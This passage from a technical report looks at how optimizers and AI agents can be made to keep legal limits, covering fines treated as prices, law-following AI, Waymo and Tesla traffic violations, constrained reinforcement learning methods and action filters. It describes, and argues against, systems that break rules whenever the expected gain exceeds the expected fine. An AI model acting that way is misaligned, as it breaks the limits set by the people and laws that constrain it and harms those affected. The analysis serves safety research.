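At a 2% chance of detection, 98 of every 100 breaches cost the operator nothing. Insurance can further weaken the link between breaking the rule and paying for it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe legal scholars disagreeing about whether liability will be enough to control AI agents. Some thought private companies could be given adequate incentives by rules like those that make employers liable for their employees. Sceptics answered that developers and operators usually carry insurance against claims, so liability makes them safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurance doesn't seem to have improved practice much in cybersecurity, which the sceptics considered similar. Insurers often don't cover fines, so this objection applies more to damages than to a nitrogen penalty.

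The person who chooses the penalty weight may also not be the person who pays. If a software company sells a farmer a planner that breaks the cap, the farmer gets the fine. When a government agency pays damages, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the software may have immunity.

Suppose each excess kilogram of nitrogen does €1.50 of harm to a stream, so that going to 219 kg does about €58 of harm per hectare. A fine of €1,200 with a 2% chance of detection is barely enough to deter the planner, and it would bring in only €24 on average for each breach. To compensate for the harm, the fine would have to be €2,900, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection (58 / 0.02), as in Becker's formula. Even then, the money would normally go to the treasury, with no guarantee that any of it reached the people downstream.

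The argument for treating a fine as a price is much stronger when the fine follows Becker's formula. An operator who still exceeds the limit then gains more than the expected harm, and pays for that harm on average. But setting such a fine requires officials to know the harm and the chance of detection, and to update the fine when either changes. I doubt many fines for nitrogen, emissions or speeding come close to meeting these requirements.

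### The day-care experiment

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the effect of introducing a fine where there had been only an obligation. Their paper, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), reports a 20-week experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late. The other four centres, the control group, had no fine. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, which was about 1,400 shekels. In week 17 the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting until week 20.

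In the centres with a fine, the number of late parents rose over the first few weeks and settled at nearly twice its earlier level, while the control group showed no such change. The number stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Or the fine may have changed how they saw the teacher's extra time, from a favour they shouldn't abuse to a service they could buy. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and it tested only one small fine in ten centres. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have had a different effect.

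An optimizer feels no guilt that a fine could displace, so adding a penalty to its reward either makes a violation less attractive or leaves its choice unchanged. The danger is in replacing an enforced limit with a penalty the size of the fine, which removes the obligation and leaves only a charge for breaking the rule, as the Haifa centres seem to have done for the parents. Legislators set fines for people who also worry about their reputation, licence and conscience, so a modest fine may be enough to deter them. An optimizer trained only on the fine lacks those other deterrents.

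### Building software to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit their users. They contrast these law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when the expected losses from breaking it exceed the expected gains. The comparison comes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the law's material consequences. An optimizer with the expected fine in its reward treats the law the same way.

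The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that people who accept a rule use it to guide and judge conduct, and don't merely predict what will happen if they break it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether software could accept a rule in this sense. They argue that developers can make it act as though it did, and that "bad" systems aren't inevitable because people design them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies legal actorship as the proposal's main innovation, under which AI agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

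The proposal concerns agents that can do computer work as well as a human expert, so it applies to a fertilizer planner only by analogy. It also doesn't settle the choice between enforced limits and learned penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read and interpret laws in ordinary language, and distinguish this from older schemes that hard-code a few rules. A developer can simply enforce a numerical cap.

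O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree with the objection that nobody wants software to obey every law perfectly. They consider it much more important that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they think obeying every law may be too burdensome. In their view, an agent probably may sometimes take an action it predicts to be unlawful. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. They also worry that if one judge could change how every law-following agent interpreted a law, that judge's mistakes would affect all of those agents at once.

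The workshop proceedings add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce, in ways legislators never intended. If a legislature set a speed limit of 30 mph expecting police to ignore drivers going 33, software that never exceeds 30 follows a stricter rule than the legislature had in mind.

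This is a good reason to revise some limits, or to publish a tolerance that applies to everyone. It is a weaker reason to treat fines as prices, because that would give the extra freedom to whoever gained most from breaking the rule and could best afford to pay.

### Waymo's parking tickets

San Francisco issued 8,309 parking tickets to the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The tickets totaled $957,008, or about $115 each, according to city records in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). There is little evidence that Waymo treats these fines as a price for breaking the rules, though it may look that way.

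Waymo's fleet grew quickly over the period, so the total needs to be scaled by fleet size. heise online's *Waymo* gives about 300 cars in San Francisco for 2024. The later figures cover the whole Bay Area.

| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Cars | Tickets per car, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | About 300 | About 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | Over 800 | About 5 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | Over 1,200 | About 6 |

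Waymo's parking tickets have risen per car as well as in total, although Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) calls them a by-product of the company's size. The later per-car figures probably understate the rate for cars working in the city, because they count the whole Bay Area fleet, some of which operates elsewhere. Tickets per trip would be a better measure, because a car that carries more passengers a day makes more stops, which could explain part of the increase.

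Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher told NewsNation in a statement that many of the 2024 tickets occurred while cars were picking up or dropping off riders, when they take "the safest action available." Carscoops' *Waymo Robotaxis Racked Up 589 Parking Tickets In A Year* adds that a car may stop in a commercial loading zone if the only alternatives are a congested main road or somewhere much further from the rider's destination. Waymo says it pays its tickets "like any other driver" and is working with the city to reduce them.

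These statements show that Waymo puts safety and the rider's convenience ahead of some parking rules, but not that its software takes the price of a ticket into account. Some of the tickets could just as well come from cars that failed to recognize a restriction, or from the company's choice of pick-up points.

The ticket locations don't establish intent either. One address near Fisherman's Wharf, 85 North Point Street, accounts for 577 tickets, about one a day. Ottenheimer (2026), in *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, argues that Waymo must know about the address and that such fines amount to a permit costing roughly $2 per car per day. The arithmetic is reasonable, but a repeated error at one kerb would produce the same pattern as a decision to pay.

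The tickets do show that fines of this size haven't stopped the violations. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told reporters that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo", according to Electrek. The North Point address, 150 Beach Street and a stretch of Drumm Street together produced 1,234 tickets, 15% of the total. A simple enforced limit that blocked unlawful stops there would have prevented those tickets, though some riders would have had to walk further.

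Austin has the same problem as San Francisco. Waymo's cars ran up $9,325 in parking fines there, with 64 violations in tow-away zones, according to *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026).

### How Waymo and Tesla treat speed limits

Waymo is much stricter about speed. Its *Past the limit* (2023) states that the company designs its cars to follow speed limits. Over ten days in San Francisco and Phoenix, its cars recorded other drivers exceeding the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road. Obeying a rule that so many drivers break is close to the automatic compliance that worried the workshop's participants, but Waymo presents it as a safety benefit.

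The policy has exceptions. For example, Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* reports that the cars may go slightly over the limit to change lanes. On freeways, Waymo lets them exceed it "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*. These exceptions depend on safety and the traffic situation, and Waymo doesn't mention the size of the fine.

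Tesla gives its cars more leeway to exceed the speed limit. The Model Y owner's manual describes a "Max Speed Offset" setting, a percentage by which the supervised driving system may exceed the detected limit to match the flow of traffic. With an offset of 10%, the car could drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. The setting in effect raises the threshold, and it involves no fine either. Sherwood News also describes videos of Tesla's robotaxis going five or more miles per hour over the limit. Supporters say keeping pace with other cars is safer. Koopman replies that driving faster is generally more dangerous, even by 5 mph, and that automated cars lack the disincentives people have, such as tickets and jail.

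In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about "Mad Max", the fastest mode of its supervised driving system. Some drivers had reported on social media that it could exceed posted limits. Shepardson, in Reuters, quotes the agency as saying that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. If so, the driver pays the ticket for a speed profile that Tesla designed, and the fine gives Tesla little direct reason to change it. The request was only an inquiry, but NHTSA had separately opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes.

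The most recent case concerns cars without a responsible human driver. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency had not decided whether to grant the petition when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared on October 13, so the speeding remains an allegation.

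Even if the claim is true, the car may have had the wrong limit. School-zone limits often apply only at certain times, and a car that fails to detect that the lower limit is active will break it whether the developer uses a hard limit or a learned penalty. A Belgian safety group reported in September 2026 that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into incidents in which Waymo's cars failed to slow or stop fully for school buses.

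### Violations without a fine in California

Under California's new rules for driverless cars, manufacturers face no fine for moving violations that they could use as a penalty in the reward function. Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see an apparent violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the violation as a possible danger to others. A manufacturer that doesn't forward the notice in time may have its permit restricted or lose it.

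The DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement in The Washington Times (2026). A notice without a fine gives a company nothing to budget for, and the possible loss of its permit may matter far more to it than a $115 ticket. Wheelfront, however, presents the lack of fines as a shortcoming that disappointed critics.

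Fines may still come from elsewhere. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor was pushing for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). By Cooter's reasoning, such a fine should be a sanction, because officials can say what the car should do much more easily than they can price the harm from delaying an ambulance, which ranges from nothing to a death.

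California restricted Waymo's permission to operate on November 17, 2026, when the DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo connected the stoppage with "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then paused freeway driving throughout the United States, where it had offered the service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

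A sanction like this is very hard to express as a penalty weight. One more violation might have no consequence, or it might lead the regulator to take every car off the freeway. The consequence also depends on what the rest of the fleet has done, because all the cars run much the same software and the regulator can restrict them together. A penalty based only on one car's expected fines would leave out nearly all of the consequences of a violation.

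## Limits that hold on average and limits that hold every time

Neither the shadow price nor the fine gives developers a dependable penalty weight. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually state the limit separately from the reward and let the training procedure find the weight. However, this limit is normally weaker than a legal one because it restricts only the average over many runs.

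The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, together with the probability of each next state. The constrained version adds a second number at every step, the cost *c*, and a cost budget *d* for the whole run. The optimizer has to find the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

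expected value of (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …) ≤ *d*

For the manure planner, a run is one year, the cost is the nitrogen added each day, and the budget is 8,500 kg.

Many definitions discount later use of the budget in the same way as later rewards, which would be a mistake here. Manure spread late in the year would hardly count, so the planner could appear to meet its budget by leaving most of the manure until autumn.

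### What an average permits

Suppose the budget is 25, and out of every ten runs nine cost 20 and one costs 70. The average is (9 × 20 + 70) / 10 = 25, so the policy meets the budget, but one run in ten costs nearly three times that amount. A manure planner that used 8,000 kg in nine years and 13,000 kg in the tenth would also average 8,500 kg, but the farmer would have broken the law in the tenth year. An average limit may even reward this pattern. If haulage is unusually expensive in some years, the planner gains by using less manure when haulage is cheap and exceeding the yearly limit when it is expensive.

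In experiments, a system can meet a limit on its average and still exceed that limit in many runs. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25 for its hazard score, and tested each version on 5,000 runs. The version with a limit on the average had a mean score of 24.4, but 36.4% of its runs exceeded the budget, and those runs averaged 46. A second version had a limit only on the excess over the budget, so low scores could not offset high ones. It exceeded the budget in 9.4% of runs, and those runs averaged 31.4.

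The stricter limit lowered the reward by only 2%, from 34.0 to 33.3, but these two versions had been trained on a range of budgets. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a separate policy for a budget of 25, the stricter limit cut violations from 32.6% of runs to 0.7% and lowered the reward by 18%. The loss in reward from the stricter limit therefore depended heavily on the training method, even within one task.

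### How a multiplier finds the weight

Most methods for meeting a cost budget use a multiplier. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and average the total cost, *C*.
2. Subtract the budget *d* to get the excess, which is negative if there is slack.
3. Multiply the excess by a step size α and add it to the multiplier λ, without letting λ fall below zero.
4. Improve the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.

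The third step is the formula

new λ = max(0, old λ + α(*C* − *d*))

In the wheat field example, the multiplier is a charge on each kilogram of nitrogen. Only a charge of €1.24 brings the planner to the cap of 180 kg, and training has to find that figure. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the planner starts at its uncapped rate of 218.8 kg, and α is 0.02. In each round, the planner moves only a quarter of the way towards the best rate for the current multiplier, (7 − λ)/0.032, because learning takes time.

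In the first round the excess is 38.8 kg, which raises the multiplier to €0.78. The best rate at that charge is about 194.5 kg, and a quarter of the way there is 212.7 kg. Later rounds continue like this:

| Round | Nitrogen, kg per hectare | Excess over the cap | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218.8 | 38.8 | €0.78 |
| 3 | 203.0 | 23.0 | €1.89 |
| 5 | 182.2 | 2.2 | €2.18 |
| 8 | 167.2 | −12.8 | €1.59 |
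| 12 | 176.7 | −3.3 | €0.94 |
| 16 | 184.2 | 4.2 | €1.14 |

The multiplier passes the correct value in round 2 but keeps rising until round 5, because the planner is still over the cap and every excess adds to the multiplier. By then the charge is far too high, and the planner falls well below the cap. The multiplier comes down only while the planner is below the cap, and it drops too far, so the planner exceeds the cap again in round 14. The swings shrink over time in this example, but a larger step size can make them grow.

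Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as integral control, in which a controller responds to the sum of all past errors. They added the other two terms of a standard PID controller, a proportional term that responds to the current excess and a derivative term that responds to how quickly the excess is changing. In round 4 of the wheat example, the planner is 12 kg over the cap but the excess is shrinking by 11 kg a round, so a derivative term would already lower the charge. A proportional term helps even on its own. If the multiplier also includes €0.02 for each kilogram of current excess, the planner dips only to 174.3 kg, and its second excess peaks at 0.6 kg instead of 4.2 kg.

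*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation near the limit as common, and *LOCU* (2026) calls choosing the three PID settings a practical bottleneck. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious.

Software can also add a delay. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports two training runs for simulated driving that began with excess costs of 45 and 150. The software's update rule rescales the first step to a fixed size, so both multipliers rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in the first round, even though one violation was larger.

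*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that the constrained problem has no duality gap, meaning that the right multiplier gives the same best score as the limit itself. The proof does not establish whether the updates settle at that multiplier. In the earlier example, the best policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. If the multiplier keeps crossing the value at which all frequencies of that action score equally, the policy can alternate between always and never taking the risk. The average frequency over training may then be right even though no single policy is.

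### A multiplier that anticipates

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the PID controller with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method starts with a temporary budget equal to the current cost and tightens it smoothly to the real one, which avoids a sudden jump in the multiplier. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the changing policy, and corrects the multiplier for that.

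The experiments compared the three kinds of multiplier, using four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
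| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row of the table, though with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal it hardly improved on the plain multiplier. Its lowest violation rate was still 29%. The PPO results also varied a lot between training runs, by 15 to 22 percentage points for ADRC. The temporary budget deliberately allows some violations early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unlawful on a real power station.

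Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot. With PPO, replacing PID with ADRC cut the violation rate from 28% to 14% but slightly lowered the reward. With TRPO, it cut the rate from 38% to 12% and raised the reward by about a quarter.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced the other classic method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), in 2017. At each update, CPO considers only policies close to the current one, where its predictions of reward and cost are fairly reliable. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget. If none is within budget, it changes the policy to reduce the cost. CPO has no multiplier that builds up from round to round.

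Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) responds to a violation immediately. But its predictions contain errors, so an update can still exceed the limit, and that limit applies only to the average over runs.

### Stricter limits

Researchers have defined several limits that control more than the average:

- A chance constraint bounds the probability of a violation. For example, at most 5% of runs may cost more than 25.
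- A limit on conditional value at risk bounds the worst cases. For example, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs must be at most 25.
- A limit on the expected excess counts only the cost above the budget. If the expected excess has to be zero, every run must comply.
- An every-step limit applies to each action or moment separately, so there is no total to spread over the run.

These limits can rank policies differently. Compare the policy from the earlier example with one that costs exactly 26 in every run:

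| Measure | Nine runs at 20, one at 70 | Ten runs at 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 26 |
| Runs over 25 | 10% | 100% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 70 | 26 |
| Average excess over 25 | 4.5 | 1 |

The first policy passes the average limit and would pass a chance constraint of 10%. The second fails both, yet it never does much harm. A chance constraint alone would treat a rare cost of 70 the same as a rare cost of 7,000.

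The strictest version is hard to train with in practice. If the permitted excess is zero, the measured excess can never fall below it, so the multiplier can rise but never come down. Moghimi and Ávila Pires solve this by tolerating a small average excess, so their method aims for compliance in nearly every run rather than guaranteeing it in all of them.

### Keeping track of the remaining allowance

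To keep to an annual cap every year, a planner needs the remaining allowance in its state. The allowance starts the year at 8,500 kg, and spreading 40 kg per hectare on ten hectares reduces it to 8,100 kg.

The planner also has to reserve part of the remaining nitrogen allowance for grazing animals, because the nitrogen they excrete counts towards the cap and can't be prevented. If 2,000 kg remain in September and the herd will excrete another 1,500 kg on the pasture by December, only 500 kg are available for spreading.

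Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained their policies on budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30, so that a user could later choose a budget without retraining. If a 50-hectare farm using a manure planner obtained a derogation to 220 kg per hectare, the developer could raise the planner's starting allowance from 8,500 to 11,000 kg, provided the training had covered such amounts. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that a discounted running total worked much worse than a plain one.

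Knowing its remaining budget doesn't make an optimizer stay within it. In the car experiment, a version that could see its remaining budget but had only an average limit still exceeded the budget in 32.6% of runs. The form of the limit determines what the optimizer gains by using that information.

### Ending future reward at a violation

Another way to discourage violations is to end the training run when one occurs, so that the optimizer loses all later reward. In a softer version, called constraints as terminations, a violation may end the run, and larger violations are more likely to do so. If a planner expects another €10,000 of reward and a violation has a 20% chance of ending the run, the violation costs it €2,000 on average.

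This works at every step and needs no separate penalty weight, but the deterrent depends on how much reward is left. In the last week of the year, with only €300 to come, the same violation costs €60. This is a serious weakness for an annual cap, which a farm is most likely to reach late in the year. The developer can avoid it by letting each training run continue over several years. The rewards must also be positive, because if only losses remained, the planner would score higher by breaking the limit and ending the run.

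Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the constraints-as-terminations method to train a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris with two arms. They found a fault in the standard version, which measures each violation against the largest one seen anywhere in the task. If one phase produces very large violations, those in a more delicate phase look negligible.

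The same could happen to a driverless car. Suppose the largest violation in training is 40 mph over the limit on a freeway, and the chance of ending the run is proportional to the excess. Driving 4 mph too fast outside a school then carries only a tenth of the maximum chance of ending the run. To avoid this, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split such a limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one for the delicate phase, each with its own scale. Their policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials and stayed within its force and collision limits.

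All of this happens during training. On a real farm, the year does not end when the planner exceeds the cap, so the planner has learned to avoid exceeding the cap but can still do so.

### Which limit fits which law

Legal limits generally apply to each averaging period separately. The table matches the report's main examples with the forms above.

| Legal limit | What must hold | What the optimizer has to track |
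|---|---|---|
| Manure nitrogen | The total in every year | Kilograms left this year |
| Monthly mean of sulphur dioxide | The average in every month | The month's balance and the operating hours left |
| Hourly means of sulphur dioxide | At most 5% of the hours in each year above 300 mg | Hours above 300 mg still allowed |
| Speed | Every moment | Current speed and the limit in force |

None of these limits caps an expected value. The usual budget does, so it approximates them only when one legal period contains so many independent events that the actual total hardly differs from the expected total.

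The monthly emission mean differs from the nitrogen cap because the plant can make up for an early excess. The developer can express the mean as a balance that rises when the concentration is above 150 mg and falls when it is below. In the earlier example, the twenty days at 160 mg raise the balance to 200, and ten days at 130 mg bring it back to zero. Ending the training run as soon as the balance went above zero would therefore forbid lawful plans. The run should end only when too few hours remain to bring the balance back down to zero. The total for manure nitrogen never falls, so an excess over 8,500 kg cannot be reversed.

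The hourly rule allows 5% of the hours that actually occur to exceed 300 mg, so meeting a chance constraint of 5% per hour doesn't guarantee compliance. If a plant runs 8,000 hours a year and each hour independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the expected number of high hours is the permitted 400, and the plant breaks the rule in about half of all years. A controller that tracks how many of the permitted high hours remain can run the plant more cautiously as that number falls.

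A speed limit has to apply at every step, not to a total over the run, because a driver can't make up for speeding by driving slowly later. Developers often enforce such limits with an action filter.

### Violations that final scores hide

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning mostly report the average cost of the finished policy. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually large comparison of this kind, testing seven methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25. They repeated each 500-million-step training run with ten random seeds.

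The plain multiplier, combined with PPO, was the most reliable method, keeping its average cost within budget in 96% of cases, compared with 79% for the PID version. But it had the highest reward of any compliant method in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level. P3O, the exact-penalty learner described earlier, had the highest reward in 8 and kept within budget in 71% of cases. A method that subtracted the cost from the reward at a fixed weight was within budget on 88% of tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest. Adding the remaining budget to the state did not help much by itself, since the method that did so kept within budget in only a quarter of cases.

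Tomilin and colleagues then examined how four of the methods trained on the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods finished within budget, but three exceeded it during training, P3O by more than the whole budget on average. The final scores don't show these overruns, or that the fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within budget but barely learned the task. Like CPO, FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy.

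PID multipliers produced smaller violations during training than plain ones on every task where either exceeded the budget. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, even though the plain multiplier was more reliable at the end of training. Developers can ignore the difference in training violations if they train only in a simulator, but not if their controller keeps learning in a real plant.

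In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, tuning affected the reward much more than the cost. Both kinds of multiplier kept the cost close to the budget across most of the settings tried, which is more encouraging than *LOCU*'s account. But changing one general PPO setting raised three methods' rewards on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of the previous best method.

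Lowering the plain multiplier's budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising the budget from 25 to 35 increased it. In the wheat field, too, the shadow price rises as the cap tightens.

### A racing task with no safe winner

Tetteh and Fleming tested many of the same methods on FormulaOne, in which a simulated car follows a walled track. Each collision costs 1 per step, the budget is 25 per run, and the first level with costs, level 1, has 200 barriers. They trained each method for a million steps, usually with three seeds. Every standard method exceeded the budget on level 1:

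| Method | Average cost on level 1 |
|---|---|
| CPO | 35.7 |
| FOCOPS | 45.1 |
| CUP, a related method | 46.9 |
| Plain multiplier | 67.9 |
| P3O | 133.0 |
| PPO without a limit | 217.0 |

One of Tetteh and Fleming's own methods was the only one to average below 25. It rewards the car when an image-recognition model rates the scene as safe, and it averaged 20.8, though results varied widely between seeds.

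On level 2, where more of the barriers are near the route, the PID multiplier met the budget of 25 on average, with a mean cost of 23.2 in testing. But 15.3% of runs exceeded the budget, and 8.7% exceeded 100, four times the budget. An average limit permits this pattern of many low-cost runs and a few with very high costs.

Even the low-cost runs are not good evidence of safe driving. Tetteh and Fleming measured progress in 1,000 test runs on level 2 for six of the methods, and no car completed the first of the seven stages. Across the six, average cost rose almost exactly in line with distance travelled, so the low-cost cars had few collisions mostly because they hardly moved.

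The comparison also depends heavily on the settings. On level 2, the plain multiplier had a mean test cost of 109 in one configuration and 11 in another. The configurations differed in the number of policy updates per round, the starting multiplier and the seeds, so Tetteh and Fleming can't tell which of these mattered. With differences this large, the order of the methods in the table means little.

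### How often and by how much

A multiplier normally stops changing when training ends. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept updating one afterwards. They studied policies that adapt to a new task by taking the record of their earlier runs as input, while the network stays fixed. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each run, depending on whether that run exceeded the budget.

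Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with the same kind of policy without a multiplier, called Safe AD, in five simulated environments. A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five and a lower final reward in four. Two of the environments have running robots with a hidden speed limit, and there the measures of violation disagreed:

| Environment and method | Runs over budget | Average excess in those runs | Average excess over all runs |
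|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 | About 2.2 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | About 6 | About 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | About 13 | About 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | About 20 | About 2.5 |

The last column is the product of the other two. On Ant, A-Lag broke the budget half as often but by twice as much, so the average excess was the same. On HalfCheetah, it broke the budget more often but by less. Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag on Ant with its multiplier fixed at zero. Turning the multiplier on reduced the share of runs over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23.

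The developer of a manure planner would need to know both how often it exceeds the cap and by how much. Each year over the cap is an offence, however small the excess, whereas the amount of nitrate that can reach the groundwater depends on the size of the excess. A penalty multiplier updated from each year's total could not prevent the first breach, because it rises only after the planner has exceeded the cap.

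## Blocking actions that would break a limit

An action filter can prevent even the first breach because it intervenes before the optimizer acts. The limit will hold even if the policy behind the filter is badly trained or still in training. But the filter needs the right information, and it has to intervene early enough, sometimes well before the optimizer reaches the limit.

### Masking, replacement and projection

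*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies filters by how they handle a forbidden action. Suppose the manure planner has 500 kg left to spread this year and has reached a ten-hectare field, where it can apply 0, 20, 40 or 60 kg per hectare. The highest rate would use 600 kg, so the filter must block it.

Action masking removes the rate of 60 from the options before the policy chooses. If the policy would have picked the four rates with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the mask sets the 40% to zero and divides the others by their sum, which gives 17%, 33% and 50%. The mask has to check every action in advance, which is easy with four rates but hard when the rate can be any number. For such cases, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of actions to fit the permitted range, but their method works only if both ranges are simple boxes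 with the same centre.

Action replacement lets the policy choose first. If it picks 60, the filter substitutes a permitted action, either chosen at random or supplied by a simple failsafe controller that might spread nothing. This filter needs only to check the proposed action and keep one certainly lawful action in reserve.

Action projection substitutes the nearest permitted action, so a proposal of 60 becomes 50 if any rate is possible. The nearest action may not be the most profitable. If the planner proposes 400 kg on one field and 300 kg on another under a total limit of 500 kg, projection takes 100 kg from each. But if extra grass on the second field is worth little, taking all 200 kg from there would be more profitable. A planner that optimizes within the limit from the start would find that plan. Krasowski and colleagues also found projection awkward in practice, because small numerical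 errors can make it seem that no permitted action exists.

### Why the filter has to act early

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a sign where the limit falls to 30, and it can brake at 2 m/s². In metres per second, the two speeds are 13.9 and 8.3, so the braking distance is

(13.9² − 8.3²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 31 m

A filter that compares the current speed with the current limit finds nothing wrong until the car reaches the sign. It then brakes as hard as it can, and the car still breaks the law for 31 metres, or nearly three seconds. To comply, the car must be below a certain speed at each point before the sign:

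| Distance to the sign | Highest speed from which the car can still comply |
|---|---|
| 31 m | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 44 km/h |
| 10 m | 38 km/h |
| 5 m | 34 km/h |
| 0 m | 30 km/h |

A car travelling at 50 km/h is within the law 20 metres before the sign, but it can no longer avoid a violation. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that appear to break no limit now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable.

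*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that meets the limit. A safe set is a part of the constraint set in which every state has some sequence of actions that keeps the system inside the safe set at all later times. An enforced limit is guaranteed to hold only if the system starts in a safe set and the filter blocks every action that would take it out of that set.

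The coal plant from the earlier example runs at 160 mg and cannot get below 140. After day 15, it would need fifteen days at 140 to offset the fifteen at 160, so running above 140 any longer would take it out of its safe set. A filter would have to hold the plant at 140 mg from day 16.

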